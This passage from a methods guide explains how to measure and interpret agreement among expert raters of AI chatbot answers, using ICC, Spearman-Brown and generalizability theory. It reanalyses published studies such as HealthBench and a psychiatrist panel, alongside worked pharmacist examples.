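The ICC treats the steps of a scale as equal in size, just as quadratic weights do in kappa. If the severity levels in the earlier table of 100 answers are numbered 1 to 4, the ICC is 0.80, the same as kappa with quadratic weights.

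### Outputs that are all alike

Suppose two pharmacists score 100 answers that are nearly all good. Both give a 4 to 81 of them and a 5 to one. The other 18 get a 4 from one pharmacist and a 5 from the other, with each pharmacist giving nine of the 5s. They agree exactly on 82% of answers and never differ by more than a point, yet the ICC is 0. Each pharmacist gives ten 5s in total, so we would expect them to agree on one 5 by chance alone, and the scores contain no evidence that any answer is better than another.

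This is the same fall in reliability as in the earlier batch of nearly equal answers. The ICC can even be negative. Liljequist and colleagues describe a negative value as simply a bad estimate, which is most likely when there are few outputs.

Very bad outputs have the opposite effect. If a researcher replaced 20 of the 200 answers with gibberish that every pharmacist scores 1, the variance between answers would rise from 0.30 to nearly 1 and consistency from 0.33 to above 0.6, even though the pharmacists would be no better at rating the other 180. For this reason, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* leaves out two reference sheets of answers that any judge could tell apart.

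Reporting the typical error in points also helps, because it does not depend on how varied the outputs are. This error, the square root of the residual variance, is 0.3 points for the 100 good answers and 0.77 points for the 200 answers that Pharmacists 3, 4 and 5 rated. By this measure, the pair with an ICC of 0 made the smaller errors.

### How many raters

The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings from the reliability of one, *R*₁:

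*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁).

Solving it for *k* shows how many raters a target reliability *R* requires:

*k* = *R*(1 − *R*₁) ÷ (*R*₁(1 − *R*)).

For a consistency of 0.80, the pharmacist example needs (0.80 × 0.667) ÷ (0.333 × 0.20) = 8 pharmacists. For an absolute agreement of 0.80, it needs 9.3, so ten. The gains shrink quickly:

| Pharmacists per answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
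| Consistency | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The formula assumes that new raters are as good as the existing ones and that their errors are independent. An error that all the pharmacists share counts as a difference between answers, so it raises the ICC.

*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) used many weak ratings in this way. Crowd workers rated how creative drawings by AI systems were, and individual raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Based on a pilot, the study used 12 raters per drawing, and the average of their ratings had a consistency of 0.80. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same value for the average of 12 ratings when a single rating has a reliability of 0.25.

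### Ten experts on torticollis

The formula also works backwards, which is useful because many studies publish only the ICC for an average. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Safety of ChatGPT for Caregivers Seeking Information*, studied advice on congenital muscular torticollis, a condition in which a tight neck muscle tilts a baby's head to one side. Ten clinical experts rated 17 answers from ChatGPT on four-point scales. The published figures are ICC(3,*k*), the consistency of the average of all ten experts. The single-expert figures below follow from

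*R*₁ = *R*ₖ ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*ₖ).

For accuracy, this is 0.875 ÷ (10 − 9 × 0.875) = 0.41.

| Field | Average of ten (95% interval) | One expert (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.875 (0.763 to 0.947) | 0.41 (0.24 to 0.64) |
| Safety | 0.827 (0.671 to 0.927) | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.56) |
| Overall quality | 0.847 (0.710 to 0.936) | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.59) |
| Readability | 0.676 (0.385 to 0.863) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.39) |

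Kim and colleagues describe agreement among the raters as "excellent" for the first three fields. The average ratings are fairly reliable, and the study uses them to pick out weak answers. But two randomly chosen experts from this group would agree only modestly about which answers are safer. A clinic that had one expert check a chatbot's answers could expect a reliability of about 0.32 for safety, compared with 0.83 for the averages.

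Readability may have the lowest ICC because the answers were similarly readable. Its average score was 3.55 out of 4, which leaves little room for differences, whereas accuracy averaged 3.04. All ten experts also rated the answers in the same order. If a mediocre answer looked better after a poor one, it did so for all of them, and the ICC would include that effect as if it were a real difference between the answers.

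The paper states which form of ICC it used, so readers can do this conversion. Without the form, a published "ICC = 0.83" could mean either that individuals agree well or that they agree poorly and the ICC is for the average of many people's ratings. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises Koo and Li's reporting guideline, under which papers should give the statistical model, whether the ICC is for one rating or an average, whether it measures absolute agreement or consistency, and the confidence interval. Koo and Li describe an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and anything higher as excellent. On that scale, the three averages described as "excellent" are only good, and the estimates for one expert are all poor.

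### Planning a study from a pilot

*Generalizability theory* extends the ICC to more sources of error. A researcher lists the conditions that could have been different without changing what the ratings are supposed to measure, such as which pharmacist rated an answer and on which day. The researcher then runs a pilot study to estimate a variance component for each source, and uses those components to predict the reliability of untried designs.

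Suppose the pharmacists rate some answers a second time in the pilot, and the repeats show that the residual of 0.60 consists of 0.45 from settled differences of opinion about particular answers and 0.15 from slips. With *k* pharmacists who each rate an answer *m* times, consistency is

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.45 ÷ *k* + 0.15 ÷ *km*).

| Design | Ratings per answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist, three times | 3 | 0.38 |
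| Three pharmacists, once each | 3 | 0.60 |
| Three pharmacists, twice each | 6 | 0.63 |
| Six pharmacists, once each | 6 | 0.75 |

Repeat ratings reduce only the slips. In this example, a pharmacist's two ratings of the same answer correlate at (0.30 + 0.45) ÷ 0.90 = 0.83, but consistency between two pharmacists is 0.33. High self-agreement is therefore weak evidence that another expert would give the same ratings.

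Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows the same pattern with simulated language-model scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. When one model scored the requests repeatedly with the same instructions, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.93. The reliability of a single score dropped to 0.74 after allowing for other models and wordings that a researcher could equally well have chosen. Repeating the scoring five times raised this only to 0.78, but four scores spread over two models and two wordings gave 0.88. For the simulated human raters, reliability was 0.69 with one rater and 0.87 with three.

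Kishore also built a preference for long responses into the models' scores. Because all the models shared this preference, it didn't show up in any of the reliability figures. Kishore found it only by comparing the models' scores with the human ones, since the gap between them grew with response length.

The main weakness of this kind of planning is that small pilots give poor estimates. With 20 answers and three pharmacists, an estimated consistency of 0.33 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.62. The number of pharmacists needed for a reliability of 0.80 could then be anything from three to more than 60. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs *N* needed to show that the ICC exceeds some minimum ρ₀ when its true value is ρ:

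*N* = 1 + 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*k* ÷ ((*k* − 1) × ln(*F*(ρ) ÷ *F*(ρ₀))²), where *F*(ρ) = (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ).

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842. If the true value is 0.33, showing that it exceeds 0.20 requires 147 answers rated by three pharmacists (441 ratings) or 81 answers rated by five (405 ratings). A pilot that large is a substantial study, so it makes sense to keep its ratings for the main analysis if the rubric doesn't change.

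### Where physicians disagree in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in HealthBench's yes/no judgments in a similar way. They call each combination of conversation, answer and criterion a case, and fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

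Differences in physicians' strictness thus explain very little of the variation. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining variation as physicians reacting differently to particular cases, plus random slips.

That interpretation needs a correction because the model has no term for the case. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the difference between them ends up in the residual, even if all the physicians agree on both.

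Two other figures from the paper make it possible to estimate how much of the residual this is. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgments. With "met" coded as 1 and "not met" as 0, the total variance is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed 22.0% of the time. The variance within a case is half the average squared difference between two judgments, so it is 0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.110. That is 62% of the total, and the other 38% must come from differences between cases. The criterion accounts for 15.8 points of this 38%, which leaves about 22 points for other differences between cases:

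| Source | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Physician's strictness | 2% |
| Criterion | 16% |
| Other differences between cases | 22% |
| Disagreement about the particular case, and slips | 60% |

These shares are approximate because the model's total variance differs slightly from 0.177. Most of the variation still comes from disagreement about particular cases, so the main finding holds. But about a quarter of the residual reflects differences between cases that physicians agree on.

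The correction also changes how HealthBench compares with another medical evaluation, in which the ICC between clinicians was 0.43. That ICC is the share of variance due to differences between outputs, and the corresponding HealthBench figure is about 0.38, which is only slightly lower. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare 0.43 with their 2.4%, which is the share due to strictness, and suggest that the yes/no format may have lowered their figure.

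Strictness can matter even when it accounts for only 2.4% of the variance. Its variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.066, so a typical physician's rate of "met" marks is six or seven percentage points above or below the average. If one physician rated all of system A's answers and another rated all of system B's, strictness alone would typically create a gap of about nine points, and rating more answers would not shrink it.

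Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for causes of the disagreement. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians split on |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| True medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high with missing context or ambiguous wording as with no uncertainty, but only 1.01 times as high with true medical uncertainty. A plausible explanation is that physicians who lack a patient's age or list of medicines each imagine a different patient, whereas physicians who know that the evidence is unclear can still agree on whether an answer makes that clear. Missing context could also cause disagreement in the invented pharmacist table. Pharmacists who picture different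 tablets will disagree when they rate answers to "Can I take ibuprofen with my tablets?", and a researcher can prevent that by naming the tablets in the question.

The effect may be smaller than it looks, though. The model described in the paper doesn't adjust for the criterion, and criteria about asking for more context were the most disputed group, with splits in 30.0% of cases. The tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The medical specialty and the wording of the text predicted little or none of it.

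No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from slips. Having physicians judge some cases twice would show whether more detailed explanations of the disagreement are worth looking for.

### More outputs or more raters

A researcher who can afford 300 ratings of each system has to choose between many answers with few raters and few answers with many. The best choice depends on what the ratings are for. The table uses the components from the pharmacist example and assumes that the same pharmacists rate every answer from both systems:

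| Answers per system | Pharmacists | Consistency of an answer's average | Standard error of one system's average | Standard error of the difference between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With *N* answers and *K* pharmacists, the variance of one system's average is 0.30 ÷ *N* + 0.10 ÷ *K* + 0.60 ÷ *NK*. The middle term comes from differences in how strict the pharmacists are, and only adding pharmacists reduces it. It cancels when comparing two systems if each pharmacist is equally strict with both, so adding answers helps that comparison most. To judge individual answers, a researcher needs more pharmacists for each one.

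The pharmacists don't all need to rate the same answers. If ten pharmacists each rate a different 30 of the 300 answers from each system, the standard error of one system's average is 0.11, lower than in any row of the table, and the standard error of the difference is still 0.08. But more than one pharmacist must rate some of the answers for the components to be estimated.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated one AI system whose outputs matched human ratings and another with added errors, then tested which combinations of items and raters revealed the second as worse. The best combination depended on the measure used to compare the systems. In simulations based on DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, comparing majority votes worked best with one rater per conversation and 1,000 ratings in total. Comparing the full spread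 of ratings needed only 500 ratings in total, but 80 raters per conversation.

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that, for studying the range of opinion, the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and more than ten are often needed. For majority votes, it recommends more items instead.

These simulations treated every rating as independent, although in practice the same people rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what this assumption does to *p*-values. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were in fact equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The study resampled the DICES ratings in two ways:

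1. *Keeping raters together.* Draw conversations at random, then draw raters at random, and use each chosen rater's ratings of all the chosen conversations. A strict rater is then strict throughout the new dataset.
2. *Ignoring who the raters are.* Draw conversations at random, then draw a new set of raters for each conversation. Strictness now varies from one conversation to the next and largely averages out.

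The researchers simulated a worse system by randomly altering 30% of its ratings. With 5,000 ratings and a comparison of majority votes, the *p*-value was 0.045 when the resampling kept each rater's ratings together and 0.019 when it ignored who gave each rating. When they altered only 20% of the ratings, the difference was significant with 25,000 ratings if the resampling ignored raters, but not even with 50,000 if it kept each rater's ratings together. For social media comments rated in batches of 20, keeping each batch and its raters together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

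In the pharmacist example, if three pharmacists score 100 answers from one system, an analyst who treats the 300 scores as independent gets a standard error of √(1.00 ÷ 300) = 0.06 for the system's average. The correct figure is 0.20, because the strictness component should be divided by three, the number of pharmacists, rather than by 300.

The mechanism carries over to experts, but researchers shouldn't apply the recommended numbers of raters to them. The raters in these datasets were mostly crowd workers and members of the public, and they rated matters such as offensiveness and the safety of conversations. Pharmacists judging a dose may differ less in strictness, and few researchers could hire 40 of them per answer. The recommended numbers are also unstable. For majority votes on DICES, the best number of raters per conversation was 1 in the earlier simulations and 40 in the later ones,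 even when the resampling ignored who the raters were.

An analyst can guard against the problem by resampling the experts as well as the answers in a bootstrap, but this works poorly with very small panels. With three pharmacists, one resample in nine contains the same pharmacist three times. Showing the difference between systems A and B separately for each expert is more informative when there are so few.

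## How far experts agree in published studies, and why they differ

HealthBench's records show which cases its physicians disagreed on, but not each physician's reasoning. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists about their reasoning and concluded that the disagreement was principled and that better measurement could not remove it. Their data support only part of this conclusion.

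### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, nine on each of ten topics, including suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, addiction and ADHD. Within each topic, the messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

Before the main ratings, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the scales, scoring practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then rated all 360 responses alone, without knowing which model had written them. They agreed least on "boundaries", which covers whether a response makes the AI's role and limits clear and recommends professional help when the user needs it.

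| Field | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
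| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These values are low, and even when the three psychiatrists' ratings are averaged, reliability is only 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the field. For comparison, Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of a psychiatric diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses.

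To compare topics, the researchers measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 5, 4 and 4 give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. Disagreement was greatest for hallucinations (0.602), suicidal thoughts (0.598) and self-harm (0.566), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). The 95% interval for the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is 0.02 to 0.26. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ADHD is the lowest of ten topics and each topic has only nine messages. Still, the experts disagreed most on topics where a bad response could be most dangerous.

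In the interviews, Rater A said they looked first for anything that could hurt someone, and they passed many responses that were safe but limited. Rater B worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and not try again. Rater C gave high marks for boundaries only when the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Rater C thought this reminder was essential because an AI cannot know how isolated a user is or what help is available to them.

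### The direction of the harm scales

The main text of the paper treats a higher harm score as more harm. On that reading, Rater C saw the most harm and also gave the lowest quality scores, which the researchers present as a sign of a coherent outlook. But the rubric in the appendix uses the opposite scale, in which a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and a 5 means no foreseeable harm.

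The averages fit the appendix, in which 5 is the least harmful rating. If 5 were the most harmful, Rater C's average of 4.73 would mean that nearly every response from four widely used models was likely to kill or permanently injure someone. So Rater C saw the least harm, and Rater B the most. Rater C may still have had a coherent view, that a response can be harmless yet inadequate, but the paper describes a different one.

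Analysts who correct for a rater's strictness have to estimate it separately for each field. Rater C's average over all eight fields is 0.22 points below the panel's, but Rater C was the most lenient rater on severity. Adding 0.22 to every score from Rater C would raise Rater C's severity average from 4.73 to 4.95, when it was already the highest on the panel.

### What a negative alpha means

A difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha even when raters agree on which responses are better. If one pharmacist scores four answers 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 2, 2 and 3, they rank the answers identically, but alpha is −0.47 with the values treated as evenly spaced, and the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is 0.11. Strictness may also explain the negative alpha for boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues read as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others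 scored low.

Alpha falls below zero here because the observed disagreement is larger than the disagreement expected by chance. The two ratings of each answer always differ by two points, because one comes from the strict pharmacist and the other from the lenient one. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from pairs of ratings drawn at random from the whole table, and some of those pairs come from the same pharmacist and differ much less.

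The psychiatrists' ratings also have a negative alpha and a small positive ICC. A positive ICC means that, averaged over the pairs of raters, their scores tended to rise and fall together. The tendency on boundaries is weak, but opposite to what the paper describes.

Differences between the three raters' averages account for 60% to 70% of all the variation in the boundaries scores, by a rough estimate from the published figures. The averages have a variance of 0.82, and scores vary around the rater's own average with a variance of about 0.5 for Rater A and about 0.2 for Rater C. The estimate assumes a variance between 0.25 and 1 for Rater B. Consistency, which ignores differences between the averages, would then be about 0.2 to 0.3 instead of 0.087. That is still poor, partly because Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%) and so hardly distinguished between them.

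In the same paper, Rater C gave a 2 to 163 (96%) of the 170 responses that Rater A scored 4 for boundaries. That is only slightly more than the 157 or so expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, because Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses.

### Responses that were mostly harmless

The responses varied little, which probably also lowered the coefficients. The panel's average severity rating was 4.33 out of 5, so most responses were close to harmless, and the researchers did not deliberately add any dangerous ones. The pharmacists who gave nearly every answer a 4 had an ICC of 0 for the same reason.

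Even with this explanation, the ratings aren't suitable for every purpose. A developer choosing between two current models needs raters who can tell such responses apart. The explanation also can't account for the 1.69-point gap between Rater A and Rater C on boundaries, because that gap doesn't depend on how varied the responses were.

The correlation between severity and likelihood ratings was 0.914, and Jafari and colleagues infer from this that the psychiatrists relied on one overall impression of risk. But the correlation may also come from the rubric, which gives a response with no harmful content a 5 on both fields. If a large share of the responses were harmless, the correlation would be high even if the psychiatrists judged the two fields separately. A better test would use only responses in which the raters found something harmful.

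### A better rubric or a record of the disagreement

The boundaries field is the paper's main example of a clash of values, but its rubric has a gap. A 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and advice to seek professional care when warranted. Many responses presumably advised the user to see a professional without mentioning being an AI, and no score describes them. Rater C gave a 2 based on the words "no disclaimer". Rater A considered it enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, which is more generous than the written definition of a 4.

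A researcher could replace this field with three yes/no questions:

- Does the response state that it comes from an AI?
- Does it recommend professional help?
- Does it diagnose the user or prescribe treatment?

The psychiatrists would probably agree on most of these questions, since the answers are mostly in the text. They might still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters. That disagreement would be worth recording, and it would no longer be mistaken for disagreement about what the response contained.

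Jafari and colleagues doubt that refining the rubric or training the experts further would help. They argue that long discussion can make experts conform to one another, and that agreeing on a single score would force someone to give up a defensible clinical view. This argument is convincing for some questions. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may prevent overreliance, but it may also drive away someone in crisis who has nobody else to talk to, and experts could still disagree about which danger is worse however the rubric was worded. Averaging their scores can also misdescribe the response. A 4 and a 2 average to 3, which in this rubric means a partial disclaimer, although the response may have had none.

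The two proposals are compatible, because a researcher can first remove the disagreement that comes from the rubric and then preserve what remains. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that a person review the responses on which the experts disagree most.

Stating the approach in advance would also make the researchers' explanation testable. Only one psychiatrist in their study used each approach, so nobody can separate its effect from that person's strictness, specialty, experience or view of AI. The researchers also interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings, and people can give coherent reasons for scores they gave on impulse. With five psychiatrists using each approach, the researchers could check whether ratings differ more between the groups than within them.

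Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the team later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The original three were therefore probably not unusual in disagreeing. The poll doesn't show why psychiatrists disagree, and the conference audience had not had 90 minutes of training.

### Agreement on safety in other studies

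Two other studies also found the lowest agreement on safety. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Lagos each answered 15 patient questions, first without AI and then with ChatGPT-3.5, an old model. Four clinicians rated the 1,080 answers on six fields. Fleiss' kappa for safety was 0.50 for the answers written with ChatGPT and 0.44 for those written without it. Kappa was highest for overall preference, at 0.77 and 0.72 respectively.

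Safety scores bunched at 4 and 5, but accuracy scores had the same medians and nearly the same spread, and agreement on accuracy was higher (0.60 and 0.62). A lack of variation therefore probably doesn't fully explain the lower agreement on safety. However, the confidence intervals for safety and accuracy overlap, so the difference in agreement is uncertain. Fleiss' kappa is unweighted, so all the values are probably lower than a weighted coefficient would give.

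Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, found a much larger difference. Five specialists rated 50 chatbot answers about bone stress injuries, which are overuse injuries common in runners. Gwet's AC2, the weighted version of AC1, was between 0.72 and 0.86 on six fields but only 0.29 on harm. Gandini and colleagues attribute the low agreement on harm to its dependence on context and individual judgment.

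A simpler explanation is that some specialists may have read the harm scale backwards. They rated every field, including "harm", from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"), so a specialist who found an answer harmless could enter 5 for excellent safety or 1 for very little harm. Even one specialist who reversed the scale would produce the largest possible disagreements on the safest answers. The middle half of the harm scores ran from 3 to 5 for four of the chatbots and from 2.25 to 5 for the fifth, a wider spread than on most other fields. Either misreading or real disagreement could explain this spread. Checking the individual ratings could settle the question, because a specialist who reversed the scale would give low harm scores to answers they scored highly for accuracy and trust.

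Other studies found that experts agreed more on safety than on accuracy. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases rated 180 chatbot answers, and the single-rater ICC was 0.90 for safety and 0.79 for accuracy. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* covers 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease, each with five raters. Fleiss' kappa for safety was 0.854, while the single-rater ICC was 0.647 for accuracy and 0.552 for empathy.

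| Study | Safety or harm | Accuracy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 0.19 (severity) | 0.20 | ICC, one rater |
| Gandini and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.84 | AC2 |
| Kim and colleagues (torticollis) | 0.32 | 0.41 | ICC, one rater |
| Munnee and colleagues, with ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.60 | Fleiss' kappa |
| Munnee and colleagues, without ChatGPT | 0.44 | 0.62 | Fleiss' kappa |
| *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* | 0.85 | 0.65 | Fleiss' kappa for safety, ICC for accuracy |
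| *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* | 0.90 | 0.79 | ICC, one rater |

Values are best compared only within a row, and with care in the row that mixes two coefficients. The table doesn't support a general rule that experts can't agree on safety.

In some studies, very high agreement on risk is weak evidence of reliable rating because almost every answer was safe. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* covered vascular surgery and anaesthesia questions. Its raters matched on 98.2% of answers, but weighted kappa was 0.491 (interval −0.02 to 1). In *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, three reviewers agreed unanimously on 245 of 250 answers from an assistant for surgical patients, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.609 (interval 0.18 to 0.86). In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language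 Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, by contrast, two evaluators gave the same risk class to 119 of 120 answers, and weighted kappa was 0.979. Raw agreement was 98% to 99% in all three studies, but only the last had enough variety in its ratings to show that the raters could tell the risk classes apart.

### Ratings against a written standard

Agreement tends to be high when experts compare an output with something already written down. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, five clinicians judged how well AI treatment recommendations matched a hospital tumour board's recorded decisions, and their ICC was 0.929. If this ICC is the reliability of their average rating, the figure for one clinician would be about 0.72, still far above the psychiatrists'.

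The contrast also appears between fields rated by the same people. For *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers rated 900 answers to questions based on a German guideline for mouth cancer. The ICC for their average rating was 0.959 for accuracy and 0.737 for clarity, equivalent to about 0.89 and 0.48 for one reviewer. Reviewers can use a guideline to decide whether an answer is accurate, but not whether it is clear. In *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, experts agreed perfectly on the field about stopping a medicine before surgery and least, with a kappa of 0.39, on one model's advice about the type of anaesthesia.

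A developer's behaviour policy is also a written standard, but applying it can take much more judgment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to reduce responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that internal guides define that behaviour and that agreement between the experts was 71% to 77%.

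Readers can't tell from this range whether the experts agreed well, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how many responses each expert found acceptable. Suppose they gave yes/no ratings and each found half of the responses acceptable. Chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each found 80% acceptable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.09 to 0.28. Reporting the share of acceptable responses would have made the range much more informative.

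There is less evidence from outside medicine, and little of it concerns specialists. Caban collected some figures in a survey of papers on evaluating AI agents. Forty contractors who ranked outputs for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, agreed 72% to 77% of the time, close to the clinicians' range. Ratings on a five-point scale in a study by Ganguli and colleagues had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32. People who audited the tasks in WebArena, a test of AI agents that use websites, reached a kappa of 0.83 when they labelled problems such as ambiguous instructions.

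Caban's own coding of the papers gives a cleaner comparison, because the same four raters (Caban and three language models) answered several questions about the same 55 papers. They agreed more about which agreement coefficient a paper used (alpha = 0.83), which the paper usually states, than about whether that coefficient suited the study's design (alpha = 0.54). Although three of the raters were language models, this difference resembles the one between accuracy and clarity in the mouth cancer study.

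### How studies document agreement

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a scoping review of 71 health care studies, shows that the panels behind such figures are usually small. One or two people did the rating in 22 studies, three to five in 25, and six or more in 21. The other three studies didn't describe the panel clearly. Only 18 studies rated safety, and five rated outputs on fields they never defined. Studies also used the same name for different constructs. "Usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity, so agreement figures for it can't be compared across studies.

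Other details needed to interpret agreement are often missing too. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, by Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, cites a review of 137 chatbot studies, which often described blinding and the reference standard poorly or not at all. The paper presents a checklist for judging the risk of bias in such studies, which pairs of physicians tested on 16 papers. The pairs agreed well overall (kappa 0.70), but much less when judging how a study had selected the AI answers (kappa 0.30).

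In Caban's survey, 26 of the 55 papers reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. By Caban's own categories, five more gave only percent agreement, which is not corrected for chance, so the total would be 31. Only 11 papers used a suitable coefficient and explained the choice.

These numbers are not an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers by hand to cover different kinds of failure, including papers known to have mismatched statistics. Five of the papers collected no ratings of their own. Others scored AI agents with a fixed computer rule, such as whether a program passed its tests, so there was no agreement between raters to measure. The three language models that checked Caban's coding had to quote evidence for their answers, and 8% to 10% of the quotations could not be found in the papers. The count of 26 is still fairly reliable for this sample, since it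 depends on the question that the four raters answered most consistently.

### Telling the causes apart

Disagreement can come from careless error, unclear rules, missing context or differing standards, and each needs a different remedy. A coefficient can't distinguish them, but a few follow-up ratings can:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | the same expert rates the output again without seeing the first rating | the rating changes, and the expert can't defend the first one |
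| Unclear rules | compare the experts' written reasons, then clarify the rubric | both noticed the same thing but scored it differently, and the new rule brings them together |
| Missing context | add details about the user and rate again | the experts agree once they picture the same person |
| Differing standards | discuss the output, then rate it again in private | the experts agree on the facts and the rules but still give different ratings |

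Pharmacists 1 and 2 disagreed about the safety of 14 answers and agreed on the other 186. The first step is to have both rate the 14 again, mixed with 40 of the 186. Suppose they now agree on five of the 14 but disagree on one of the 40. One new disagreement in 40 suggests about five among all 186, which would offset the five that were resolved and leave the total about the same. The pharmacists would still be making slips, but on different answers. Without the 40 extra answers, the researcher would have concluded that a second look improves agreement.

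The researcher then reads the written reasons for the other nine. On four answers, both pharmacists noted that an important warning came only in the last line, and one of them marked the answer unsafe because readers might miss the warning. The rubric therefore needs a rule for warnings that appear only at the end. The reasons are most useful if the pharmacists wrote them during the first rating, since reasons written later may be attempts to justify the rating.

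On three more answers, one pharmacist was thinking of a healthy adult and the other of an older person with kidney disease. When the researcher adds the reader's age and medicines to the question, the two agree. But the ratings then measure safety only for the person described, and the same answer may still be unsafe for other people who type the original question.

Two answers are left to discuss. If the pharmacists disagreed on the first because one of them did not know about a drug interaction, the problem was a gap in knowledge, and the official product information can settle the matter. On the second, both accept that about one reader in 10,000 would be harmed, but only one thinks this requires a warning. They have different standards, so both marks should stay in the table. Discussion has to come after the other tests, because the pharmacists' ratings of those answers are no longer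 independent once they have heard each other's arguments.

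## Combining several ratings into one value per output

After these checks, some answers will still have two defensible ratings. But a developer has to either release or withhold each answer, and many analyses need a single value per answer. The rule for combining ratings can change the share of answers counted as unsafe by a factor of ten.

### Simple rules

Five pharmacists earlier marked 200 answers as safe or unsafe. Thirty answers received at least one "unsafe" mark, and three received all five. The same marks produce very different rates:

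| Rule | Answers counted as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if all five say so | 3 | 1.5% |
| Unsafe if a majority says so | 10 | 5% |
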